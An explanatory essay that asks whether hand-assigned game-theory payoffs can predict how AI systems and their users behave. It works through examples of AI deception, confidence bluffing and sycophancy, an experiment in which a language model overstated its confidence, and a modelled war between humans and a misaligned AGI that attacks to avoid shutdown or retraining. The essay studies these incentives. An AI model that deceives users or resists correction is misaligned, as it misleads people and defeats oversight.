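# Can hand-assigned payoffs for AI honesty and user compliance support predictions about real systems?

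## What payoffs are and how modellers assign them to an AI and its user

Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. Some researchers apply it to AI systems and the people who use them. A typical model has two players, an AI that can report truthfully or not and a user who can rely on the report or not. The modeller assigns each player a payoff, meaning a gain or loss, for each combination of choices, then works out what the players would do if each pursued the largest payoff. The modeller may then treat the answer as a claim about real AI products. The payoffs are often hand-assigned, which means the modeller chose them by judgement rather than measuring them or deriving them from data. Researchers disagree about whether a result built on such numbers can support a prediction about a real system.

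*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with a series of tasks. The user can do a task alone, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an AI to attempt it for a fee that is smaller than the effort. Before the user decides, the AI reports how confident it is. The user's payoff is the value of a finished task minus the fee or the effort. A strategic AI's payoff is the fee, which it collects whenever the user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds. Choosing this payoff involves a judgement about what an AI might aim for. Arghal and colleagues justify it by noting that tuning models on human feedback can produce manipulative and flattering behaviour without anyone designing such an aim. Other modellers assign specific numbers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example in which one type of user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses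 1.5 from a hallucinated one, while a second type gains 3 and loses 10. With these and a few other chosen values, the effort spent on verifying answers levels off at about 1.97, where fewer than 2% of answers are hallucinations.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is the number a modeller assigns to an outcome for one player, and a higher number means the player prefers that outcome more. Money may affect a payoff, but the payoff is not itself an amount of money. As Till Grüne-Yanoff explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the number has to reflect everything about the outcome that matters to the player, including promises, guilt and the welfare of others. Likewise, if training has given an AI some aversion to lying, its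 payoff for a successful lie should include that aversion. A modeller who leaves it out is describing a different game from the one the AI is playing.

A payoff also doesn't have to reflect what is good for the player. Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, use the economist John Harsanyi's distinction between the preferences people actually have and those they would have under ideal conditions. They propose predicting behaviour from the actual preferences and judging welfare by the ideal ones. A user who likes fluent answers and hates looking things up may accept far more answers unchecked than is good for them. A modeller forecasting that user's behaviour needs payoffs based on these actual preferences, even if they lead to unwise choices.

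Solving a game means working out what the players will do, given some assumption about how they choose. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Some games have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Game theorists therefore let players randomise, an extension that Rasmusen (2005) calls "often useful and realistic" in a textbook chapter. In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose among their actions with fixed probabilities, which in matching pennies are half and half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

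### What a utility number means

Unless players randomise between choices, only the order of their payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* writes one ranking of three items first as 3, 2 and 1, and then as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. The two lists carry the same information, and neither measures a quantity of anything. Such numbers are ordinal, and an ordinal result is a conclusion that depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

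A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare average payoffs, because averages also depend on how far apart the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses. A toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats a toss between 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second toss now wins by 5 to 3. A player who randomises, or whose opponent does, compares averages of this kind, so the payoffs in a mixed equilibrium must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

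Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to give the spacing between payoffs a meaning. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. If they have no preference between the two when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the probability-weighted average of such numbers, and that these choices determine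 the numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit.

One player's payoffs therefore cannot be compared with another's. Each scale shows how one player weighs their own outcomes against each other, and nothing in the procedure links the scales of different players. Two people may give identical answers about the three cities even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option. So if a model gives an AI and its user a payoff of 4 each, the two have not received equal amounts of anything, and the sum of 8 has no meaning.

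### A small game between an AI and its user

When an AI answers a question, it is honest if it reports what it has grounds to believe, and it deceives if it reports something it has grounds to think false. The user cannot tell which from the answer alone. The user can comply by acting on the answer as given, or check by spending time or effort to verify it first.

The modeller assigns these payoffs by hand. The user gets 4 for acting on an honest answer without checking it, and −4 for acting on a deceptive one, because doing so causes harm. Checking subtracts 1, so the user gets 3 when they check an honest answer. When they check a deceptive answer, they avoid the harm and get −1. The AI gets 2 for honesty whether or not the user checks, 4 for undetected deception, and −2 for detected deception.

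| | AI is honest | AI deceives |
|---|---|---|
| **User complies** | user 4, AI 2 | user −4, AI 4 |
| **User checks** | user 3, AI 2 | user −1, AI −2 |

For every pair of definite choices, either the AI or the user gains by switching. If the AI is honest and the user complies, the AI does better to deceive (4 instead of 2). If the AI deceives, the user does better to check than to comply (−1 instead of −4). Once the user checks, the AI does better to be honest (2 instead of −2). Once the AI is honest, the user does better to skip the check and comply (4 instead of 3), which returns them to the first pair of choices. Economists call a game with this circular structure an inspection game, and have used such games to study arms control, auditing and tax enforcement.

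The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed. Let *p* be the probability that the AI deceives. The user's average payoffs are:

- from complying, 4(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 4 − 8*p*
- from checking, 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*

In equilibrium, complying and checking must give the user the same average payoff. If complying gave more, the user would always comply and the AI would always deceive, so the user would do better to check. If checking gave more, the user would always check and the AI would always be honest, so the user would do better to comply. Setting the two averages equal, 4 − 8*p* = 3 − 4*p*, gives *p* = 1/4, so the AI deceives 25% of the time.

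The AI's payoffs determine the user's rate of compliance in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that the user complies. Honesty gives the AI 2 for certain, and deception gives it 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2 on average. The two are equal when *q* = 2/3, so the user complies two thirds of the time. Combining this with the AI's rate of deception, the user acts on a deceptive answer in one case out of six and catches the AI deceiving in one out of twelve. Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, which has some odd consequences when the payoffs change.

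The 25% can be read as the share of deceptive answers over many conversations, even if the AI never chooses at random. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that nearly the same frequencies arise when each player makes a definite choice every time, provided that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other cannot see.

Under the lottery method, these payoffs amount to claims about the preferences of the AI and the user, and those claims could be false. On the AI's scale, honesty at 2 lies two thirds of the way from detected deception at −2 to undetected deception at 4. The modeller is therefore claiming that the AI is indifferent between an honest answer and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of deceiving successfully and a one-third chance of getting caught. A user who complies two thirds of the time offers the AI exactly that gamble, which explains the value of *q*. Similarly, the user's 3 means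 that the user is indifferent between checking an honest answer and a gamble with a seven-eighths chance of acting on an honest answer and a one-eighth chance of acting on a deceptive one.

Multiplying all the AI's payoffs by ten doesn't change either player's preferences. The equation becomes 60*q* − 20 = 20, so *q* is still 2/3. But the multiplication can change which outcome has the higher combined payoff, so adding the two players' payoffs doesn't show which outcome is better for the pair. On the original numbers, honesty with compliance totals 6 and successful deception totals 0. After the multiplication, the totals are 24 and 36.

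### A theorem, a conditional claim and a forecast

The sentence "the AI deceives 25% of the time" can stand for three different claims.

The central result of *The Confidence Game*, that honest reporting by a strategic AI is not an equilibrium, is a theorem about the model alone. It follows by algebra from the payoff table and the definition of equilibrium, so no observation of any AI could count against it. Some theorists see all of game theory this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their view to the economist Paul Samuelson, who redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. On this view, game theory is a body of mathematics that experience may show to be unhelpful but cannot refute.

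A conditional claim is about what happens in the world if certain conditions hold. For example, if an AI and its user have payoffs like these and play the equilibrium, the AI will deceive about a quarter of the time. An experimenter can try to create those conditions and watch what happens. Arghal and colleagues did something close to this when they put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The direction fits the theory, but where the equilibrium predicted that the AI would inflate every report, the model did so less often.

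The second condition, that players reach an equilibrium, may also fail. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements can be relied on to bring players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Players may still converge in a particular small game, but a modeller has to argue that they will.

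A forecast makes an unconditional claim about real systems, such as "deployed assistants deceive their users in about a quarter of their answers". It is true only if real assistants and users have payoffs close enough to the assigned ones and behave as the solution requires. The dispute over hand-assigned payoffs is about forecasts, because nobody contests the algebra and a conditional claim asserts nothing about any product on the market. Grüne-Yanoff calls payoffs the "most contentious aspect" of modelling a situation as a game, and quotes the economist Jörgen Weibull's complaint that even experimenters, who specify the rules of their games with care, tend "to simply hypothesize subjects' preferences". Critics add that a modeller whose prediction fails can always revise the payoffs to fit the result. Unless something other than the prediction constrains the payoffs, no observation can count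 against the forecast.

How tightly payoffs are constrained depends on where they come from. A modeller can invent them, as in the small game above. Experts can supply them by ranking the outcomes and naming the gambles that they think the AI or the user would find equally good. An analyst can infer them from the choices people make, or from the options a language model picks in an experiment, by finding numbers that would account for those choices. Training can also set them, to the extent that a developer rewards some outputs and penalises others and the finished model comes to prefer what the developer rewarded.

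## The case that assigned payoffs are enough

Modellers who choose payoffs by judgement can defend the practice without claiming that their numbers are accurate. Many conclusions depend only on how the players rank the outcomes, and others hold across a wide range of payoffs. A model can also serve as an analogy, or as proof that something is possible, even if nobody treats it as a forecast.

### Conclusions that need only a ranking

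Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how AI use could erode shared standards of accuracy. The players are two people who both use AI, rather than an AI and its user. Each can use AI responsibly, verifying its output when the task requires it, or delegate, getting more done by accepting whatever looks good enough. Hila assumes an order of preference for the outcomes but assigns them no numbers. Each person most prefers to delegate while the other verifies, followed by both verifying, then both delegating, and finally verifying while the other delegates.

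Given this ranking, both users will delegate, because each does better by delegating whatever the other does. If the other person verifies, delegating gives a user their first choice instead of their second. If the other person delegates, it gives them their third choice instead of their fourth. Both therefore end up with their third choice, when they could have had their second by both verifying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the outcomes, so an expert who can rank them can draw the conclusion without knowing how far apart they are.

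Hila's other game is about small groups that must decide whether to disclose their use of AI and record where their material came from. Everyone prefers a group in which all disclose to one in which nobody does, but each member would rather do what the others do than act alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Suppose that in a group of two, a member gets 4 if both disclose, 2 if neither does, 1 for keeping quiet while the other discloses, and 0 for disclosing alone. Disclosing is then worthwhile if the other member is at least 40% likely to disclose. If a member who discloses alone loses their job, and the 0 becomes −10, the ranking stays the same but the threshold rises to 80%.

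The size of the payoffs also matters for remedies. Hila argues that institutions can restore responsible use through audits and penalties, which change what users gain by delegating. The ranking implies that a large enough penalty would work, but it doesn't show how large, because it doesn't measure how much users gain by delegating. Size also matters in Hila's account of how whole populations become locked in to delegation. In that account, the payoff from delegating is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Quality eventually falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Whether the bonus outweighs that decline depends on their sizes, which Hila doesn't estimate.

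In the small game between an AI and its user, each player's ranking of the outcomes is enough to show that some deception and some checking must occur in equilibrium. Any payoffs that preserve these rankings produce the same cycle of best responses, but the 25% rate of deception depends on the particular numbers.

A ranking is easier to defend than a set of numbers, but it is still an empirical claim. If the AI in the small game liked honesty at least as much as undetected deception, it would have no reason to deceive, and the user could comply every time. Hila's ranking may also be wrong for some of the users it is meant to describe, such as those who use AI mainly to understand a subject. They might prefer to verify when others do, even if they would stop once everyone else had stopped. If both users were like this, responsible use by both would also be an equilibrium. So a forecast based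 on a ranking still needs evidence about what real users and AI systems prefer.

### Results proved in symbols

A modeller can also write the payoffs as letters and prove a result for every value that meets certain conditions. In the small game, let *k* be what a user loses by checking an answer and *L* the harm the user avoids by checking a deceptive one. Checking loses *k* if the answer is honest and gains *L* − *k* if it is deceptive. The expected loss and gain balance when the AI deceives at a rate of *k*/*L*, which is 1/4 for the original payoffs. The formula holds whenever *k* is greater than zero and less than *L*. The modeller can therefore predict that lowering *k* will reduce deception, without knowing the value of *k* or *L*.

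Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, use this method to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they already believe. A user asks a question whose answer is a quantity, such as how much weight people lose on a certain diet, and already has a rough idea of the answer. The company advertises its AI as highly accurate, but the AI may be less accurate than advertised on this topic, and the user can't tell. The company decides in advance how a less accurate AI will turn its estimates into answers. Its only aim is to keep the user as confident as possible that the AI is as good as advertised. It gains nothing when the AI agrees with the user, and a check harms it only through what the check reveals.

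If users check every answer at the same rate, a company whose AI is less accurate than advertised does best by exaggerating how much the AI disagrees with users, rather than by flattering them. A highly accurate AI relies mostly on its own evidence, so its answers often differ a lot from what the user expected. A less accurate AI's honest estimates stay closer to the user's view, so it has to exaggerate the difference to pass for the better AI. Suppose the advertised AI would give its own evidence a weight of 97%, and the actual one can justify only 30%. If nobody checks, the best policy is to give answers that differ from the user's view by about 1.8 times as much as the honest estimate does. This factor falls to about 1.19 if users check a quarter of answers, and to about 1.06 if they check all of them.

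The result changes if users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check tends to damage the less accurate AI's reputation even when it has been honest, because its estimates tend to fall further from the truth. It can avoid some checks by shifting its answers towards what the user already believes, but this makes them less accurate, which counts against the AI if the user does check. Halving a small shift halves the benefit but quarters the harm, so a small enough shift is worthwhile. When the advertised accuracy is high enough, the benefit also outweighs the incentive to exaggerate. Cheng and Reshidi prove that under the best policy, the AI then shifts its answers towards the user's view throughout any chosen range of estimates over which checking rises with surprise. In one example, users never check an answer that matches their view and check up to a quarter of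 surprising ones. The AI shifts about 85% of its estimates towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

These results hold for many levels of accuracy and many patterns of checking, and they give predictions that researchers could test without estimating any payoffs. For example, if the advertised accuracy is fixed, sycophancy should fade both on topics where the AI has almost no information and on topics where it is nearly as good as advertised. But the proofs cover only one objective. Cheng and Reshidi made a judgement that the company cares about looking accurate, because users leave once they are convinced that the AI is worse than advertised. A company that also worried about liability for wrong answers would face a different problem. Modelling choices unrelated to payoffs matter too. In a 2006 model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, a source names one of two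 possible answers instead of giving an estimate, and the same wish to look accurate leads it to conform to its audience's beliefs.

Arghal and colleagues also use symbols rather than numbers, and one of their results doesn't depend on the size of a payoff. Some of the AIs in their model are honest by assumption and others are strategic, and the user doesn't know which kind they have. If the user took every report to be honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic AI could then bluff without harming its reputation, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

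How often a strategic AI bluffs depends on how well its reputation would survive a failure. Arghal and colleagues analyse two rounds with a user who delegates only after a confident report. If the user would still trust the AI after a failure, the AI bluffs on every hard task by claiming high confidence. If a single failure would end that trust, the AI weighs the current fee against the next one. Let *c* be the fee, *w* the weight the AI gives to the current round, 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the next, and *f* the chance of failing at a hard task. Bluffing earns *wc* now and puts *f*(1 − *w*)*c* at risk. The fee cancels out, so the AI bluffs on every hard task if *w* is greater than *f*(1 − *w*). If hard tasks fail 85% of the time, this happens once the current round's weight exceeds about 0.46. Below that, the AI bluffs on only some hard tasks, and more often when the user trusts it more.

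An AI can also gain by understating its confidence, but only if the user believes that honest AIs are in the minority. This condition doesn't depend on the fee, effort or task value, so a modeller who got all three wrong would still get the condition right if the rest of the model was correct.

A formal proof covers only the quantities the modeller represents, and Arghal and colleagues include no term for an aversion to lying. If a strategic AI disliked lying more than it valued the fee, it would report honestly in the last round, and the theorem that rules out honest reporting would not apply.

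To forecast what a deployed system will do, a researcher would also have to show that the system falls within the region the proof covers. For *The Confidence Game*, the researcher would need to find out how far users trust the AI's honesty and ability, and how the AI weighs present fees against future ones. For Cheng and Reshidi's model, the researcher would need to measure the AI's accuracy on each topic and how often users check more and less surprising answers. Their theorem guarantees that some level of advertised accuracy is high enough to produce flattery across a given range, but doesn't specify that level. They also provide a separate condition that guarantees at least some flattery, which a researcher could evaluate from these measurements.

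A prediction gains some support if models with different assumptions all produce it. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, model emotional-support chatbots that misreport users' emotional states to keep them engaged, and find that more sceptical users get more honest reports. In *The Confidence Game*, an AI that could lose the user's trust through a single failure also bluffs less when the user trusts it less. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking all answers more often also reduces exaggeration, but reserving the extra checks for surprising answers can replace exaggeration with flattery. The three models therefore don't support a general prediction that more scepticism makes AI more honest, because the effect depends on the kind of scepticism.

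### Varying one payoff while holding others fixed

If a model is too complicated to solve in symbols, a modeller can compute its results for a series of values. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for the cost of monitoring AI. Developers in the model can make safe systems at extra cost or make unsafe ones and risk a penalty. Users have five strategies, including always adopting AI, never adopting it, and monitoring it closely until it has behaved well for several rounds. In the main analysis, people copy strategies that have done well for others. The paper doesn't assume that anyone works out an equilibrium.

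Bashir and colleagues show algebraically that a world in which every developer makes safe systems and every user adopts AI without monitoring is stable if the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of safety, and unstable if the penalty is smaller. For their other results, they set the values by hand. In one set of simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one is worth −0.8, adoption is worth 4 to the developer, the cost of safety is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1. When the monitoring cost is low, all developers come to make safe systems. When it is 0.5, they switch back and forth between safe and unsafe systems. When it is 1, most users eventually abandon AI and developers stop making it safe.

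Varying a payoff shows that a result doesn't depend on one convenient value. But the cost at which safety collapsed also depended on how the players learned. Bashir and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but had the players learn by trial and error instead of copying. Safe development then survived a monitoring cost of 1 and collapsed at 2. When the players tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers still made safe systems at a cost of 2. When they learned faster and experimented less, safety collapsed at 1 again. Costly monitoring made unsafe development more likely in every version, so the simulations support a comparative prediction. They can't show how expensive monitoring has to be before a real market fails, especially because nobody has established what a cost of 1 corresponds to in minutes or money.

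### Analogies and existence proofs

Some economists think that a model can be valuable without predicting anything. In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) suggest that economists often treat a model as an invented case and compare it with real situations, much as people compare a new problem with past experience. They illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the other accepts it. Experiments have produced different results, which would refute the model if it were a general rule. Gilboa and colleagues see the model and the experiment as two cases. Someone predicting the outcome of a real negotiation has to judge which case it resembles more, given the people,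 the sums at stake and the time they have to decide.

On this view, simple assumptions make resemblances between situations easier to spot than realistic ones do. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a student who has learned a model in which able workers get an education to signal their ability to employers. The student should be able to see why a new lawyer in town might sign a five-year lease when a six-month one was available at the same rate. A more detailed model of universities would make that connection harder to see. Similarly, a simple game between an AI and its user might help someone recognise the same incentives in a medical chatbot and a coding assistant.

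Gilboa and colleagues describe how economists work, without claiming that this is the best method. They also accept that the theorist's contribution "falls short of a testable prediction" until someone specifies how to measure similarity and how to derive predictions from it. The similarity between the model and a real AI and its user would depend largely on whether the AI gains from undetected deception and whether checking is worth the user's effort. The modeller answered these questions by assigning payoffs, but treating the model as an analogy leaves the reader to answer them for the real system.

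A model can also serve as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coin on an eight-by-eight board. In one version, a coin moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply segregated areas tend to form, even though the rule doesn't require any coin to be in the local majority. This one example disproves the idea that segregation can arise only from policy or from strong preferences for it, even if the preferences in the model don't match those of any real city.

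Existence proofs are useful in AI safety, where questions often concern what a system might do. Cheng and Reshidi's model is a counterexample to the idea that sycophancy must disappear if developers stop rewarding AI for agreeing with users. Anyone who argues that a product can't flatter its users because its training never rewarded agreement has to explain why the model's mechanism doesn't apply. But an existence proof doesn't show how common flattery is, since it is equally consistent with flattery in half of all answers and in one answer in a million.

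Sugden thinks Schelling wanted to establish more than a possibility, and sets out the inference that such a prediction would need. If certain causes produce a pattern in the model, and those causes also operate in the real world, there is reason to expect the pattern there too. The conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, because the model is a single invented world and the real one may differ from it in ways that matter. Sugden argues that the inference is stronger the more credible the model is as an account of how things could have been. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, Sugden adds that a model's assumptions have to fit each other and what people know about causes in the real world. Showing that a result survives changes to the assumptions isn't enough, since that reasoning "remains in the world of models".

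In a model of AI deception, one cause is the AI's preference for undetected deception over honesty. Sugden's inference requires evidence that real AI systems have that preference, or at least behave as if they do, and a modeller can't provide that evidence by assigning a payoff.

Milton Friedman argued in *The methodology of positive economics* (1953) that a theory should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. He compared economic agents to expert billiard players, who make their shots as if they had calculated all the angles. In a passage reproduced by Evonomics, he explains that nobody has to believe the players do the calculations, because they wouldn't be experts if they couldn't get much the same results some other way. Similarly, an AI might behave as if it were maximising the assigned payoffs even if it had no preferences.

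Friedman's argument could justify a forecast about a deployed system only if the model had already predicted well. Billiard experts have a record of successful shots, so it is reasonable to model them as if they calculated. A game with newly chosen payoffs has no comparable record. Gilboa and colleagues point out that Friedman was defending false assumptions about individuals that lead to accurate conclusions about markets, and that his defence has become harder to apply as economists have turned to individual behaviour. The same difficulty applies to a forecast that an AI will deceive a particular share of its users, because that forecast is also about individual behaviour.

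A modeller can't defend the same claim as both a forecast and an analogy. Suppose a modeller uses a game to predict that an assistant will deceive users in 25% of its answers, and researchers find deception in 3%. By Friedman's standard, the prediction has failed. The modeller can reply that the game was only an analogy, but then the game gave no reason to expect 25%.

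## The case that assigned payoffs decide the conclusion

Critics of hand-assigned payoffs argue that whoever picks the payoffs also picks the equilibrium. In the small game between an AI and its user, the AI deceives 25% of the time on the original numbers. If undetected deception is worth 1 to the AI instead of 4, honesty is always its better choice, so it never deceives. If checking lowers the user's payoff by 5 instead of 1, that loss is larger than the harm checking prevents, so the user never checks and the AI always deceives. A modeller could have picked whichever numbers matched what they already believed about AI honesty.

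On this view, the mathematics makes a prediction seem more certain without adding evidence for it. Any doubt about a proof's premises carries over to its conclusion. If a modeller is 60% sure that an AI prefers undetected deception to honesty, a model that depends on that preference can't justify more than 60% confidence in its prediction. Two disputes over larger games, one about war between humans and AI and the other about the race to build advanced AI, show how much a conclusion can depend on a single comparison between payoffs.

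### A war between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The AI is misaligned, so it pursues goals humans don't want. Each side can attack the other by trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. Humans might attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it.

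| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks). Both sides therefore attack, though both would have preferred mutual peace, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein conclude that mutual attack is the likely outcome under present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property.

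Salib and Goldstein write that the "exact payoff numbers chosen do not matter", because only the relationship between them determines the outcome, but they assigned that relationship too. They defend it with four assumptions: an attacker can gain the other side's resources, attacks are costly, it is better to attack than to be attacked, and mutual attacks destroy more than a one-sided attack does. These assumptions are plausible, but they don't establish that attacking a peaceful opponent is better than peace, which depends on how much an attack destroys. Salib and Goldstein add the two sides' payoffs together as total value, which makes sense if the payoffs are shares of a common stock of resources. Peace then yields 6,000, and a one-sided attack leaves 5,000, all of it for the attacker. The table therefore assumes that the attack destroys a sixth of the total. If it destroyed more than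 half, the attacker would end up with less than the 3,000 it gets from peace.

An attack might destroy that much if the two sides already depended on each other, for example because people maintained the AI's data centres and the AI ran much of the economy. Suppose the attacker is left with 2,500, and nothing else changes:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | humans 2,500, AI 0 |
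| **Humans ignore** | humans 0, AI 2,500 | humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking an opponent that leaves it alone. War is an equilibrium too, since a side that expects an attack still does better to fight. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these payoffs, each side will keep the peace if it is at least two thirds confident that the other will. Changing the original table so that mutual attack is worth −1,000 to each side instead of 1,000 produces a third game, called chicken. Each side would then rather give in than fight back, so if neither randomizes, the equilibria are those in which one side attacks and the other doesn't.

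Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a stag hunt or a game of chicken could also describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies to many conflicts and partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. The second reason makes sense for designing a remedy, since a law that prevents war in the hardest case may well prevent it in easier ones, but it is no reason to think we will face the hardest case.

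Salib and Goldstein also use sensitivity to payoffs to argue against giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can exploit an AI that obeys them, and the protections transfer some of the humans' gains to the AI. If humans gain 5,000 from exploitation, they can give up 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting (1,500 instead of 1,000), and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone (3,500 instead of 3,000). If humans gain only 3,999, no transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need to keep more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the protections aren't a robust way to prevent conflict. Critics can apply the same test to the prisoner's dilemma, which disappears when the 5,000 falls below 3,000. That is a larger change than the protections can withstand, but nobody knows how large an error to allow for.

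The remedy Salib and Goldstein favour is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. In their model, each trade between humans and AIs is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. They ignore discounting (giving later gains less weight) and suggest in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. With their payoffs, that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, either because the players are impatient or because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each time that trading will end, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. A larger gain from each trade would raise the 0.06% limit, but the 3 is also an assigned payoff.

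Salib and Goldstein point out that war remains an equilibrium even with contracts. If lasting trade is worth just over 5,000, a side should choose trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other side will too. If trade is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, which would make peace a much safer choice than war. Their case for contracts therefore depends more on that economic forecast than on the payoffs in the original table.

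### The race to build advanced AI

Many people describe the competition between the United States and China, or between AI companies, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this account, both sides would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but each does better by building it, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges this by writing out the payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it may lose control of it, which is a catastrophe for everyone. If that side keeps control, it gains as much as the other side loses. If both build, each has an even chance of building it first.

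Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. One side's average payoffs then depend on the chance that the winner loses control:

| | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **5% chance: pause** | 0 | −14 |
| **5% chance: build** | 5 | −4.5 |
| **20% chance: pause** | 0 | −26 |
| **20% chance: build** | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the other side builds, so the game is a stag hunt and an agreement to pause can be an equilibrium. People can agree that falling behind a rival is bad and still disagree about whether building alone is better than neither side building.

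The two options are equally good when the chance of catastrophe is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from catastrophe. This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, an assumption Ash didn't state.

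The post's author thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, because it would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. One commenter replied that winning could be as good as catastrophe is bad, since the winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe. The commenter added that a leader who expects to die of old age might personally gain a great deal from technology that prevents it. The threshold depends only on how leaders weigh these outcomes, which neither of them measured.

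Ash also worried that a rival could build in secret, and that a country that had paused would have no way to retaliate, since an AI can't be kept in a silo like a missile. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that a worse payoff for losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side can't lose the race if it builds alone or if neither side builds. That is correct, but the payoff for losing still affects whether an agreement will hold. In the 20% example, where losing is worth −10, a side should pause if it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If losing is worth −40, it needs to be at least 67% confident. The game is a stag hunt either way, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would care about the difference.

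Defenders of assigned payoffs can cite this dispute as evidence. In prose, the dispute over Ash's argument could have gone on indefinitely, with one side stressing the danger of losing and the other the danger of catastrophe. Writing out the payoffs showed which comparison separates the two sides and how they would have to weigh the outcomes to reach different answers. Grace (2026) makes a similar point without a payoff table in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. The table adds a formula for when going fast would be good for that competitor.

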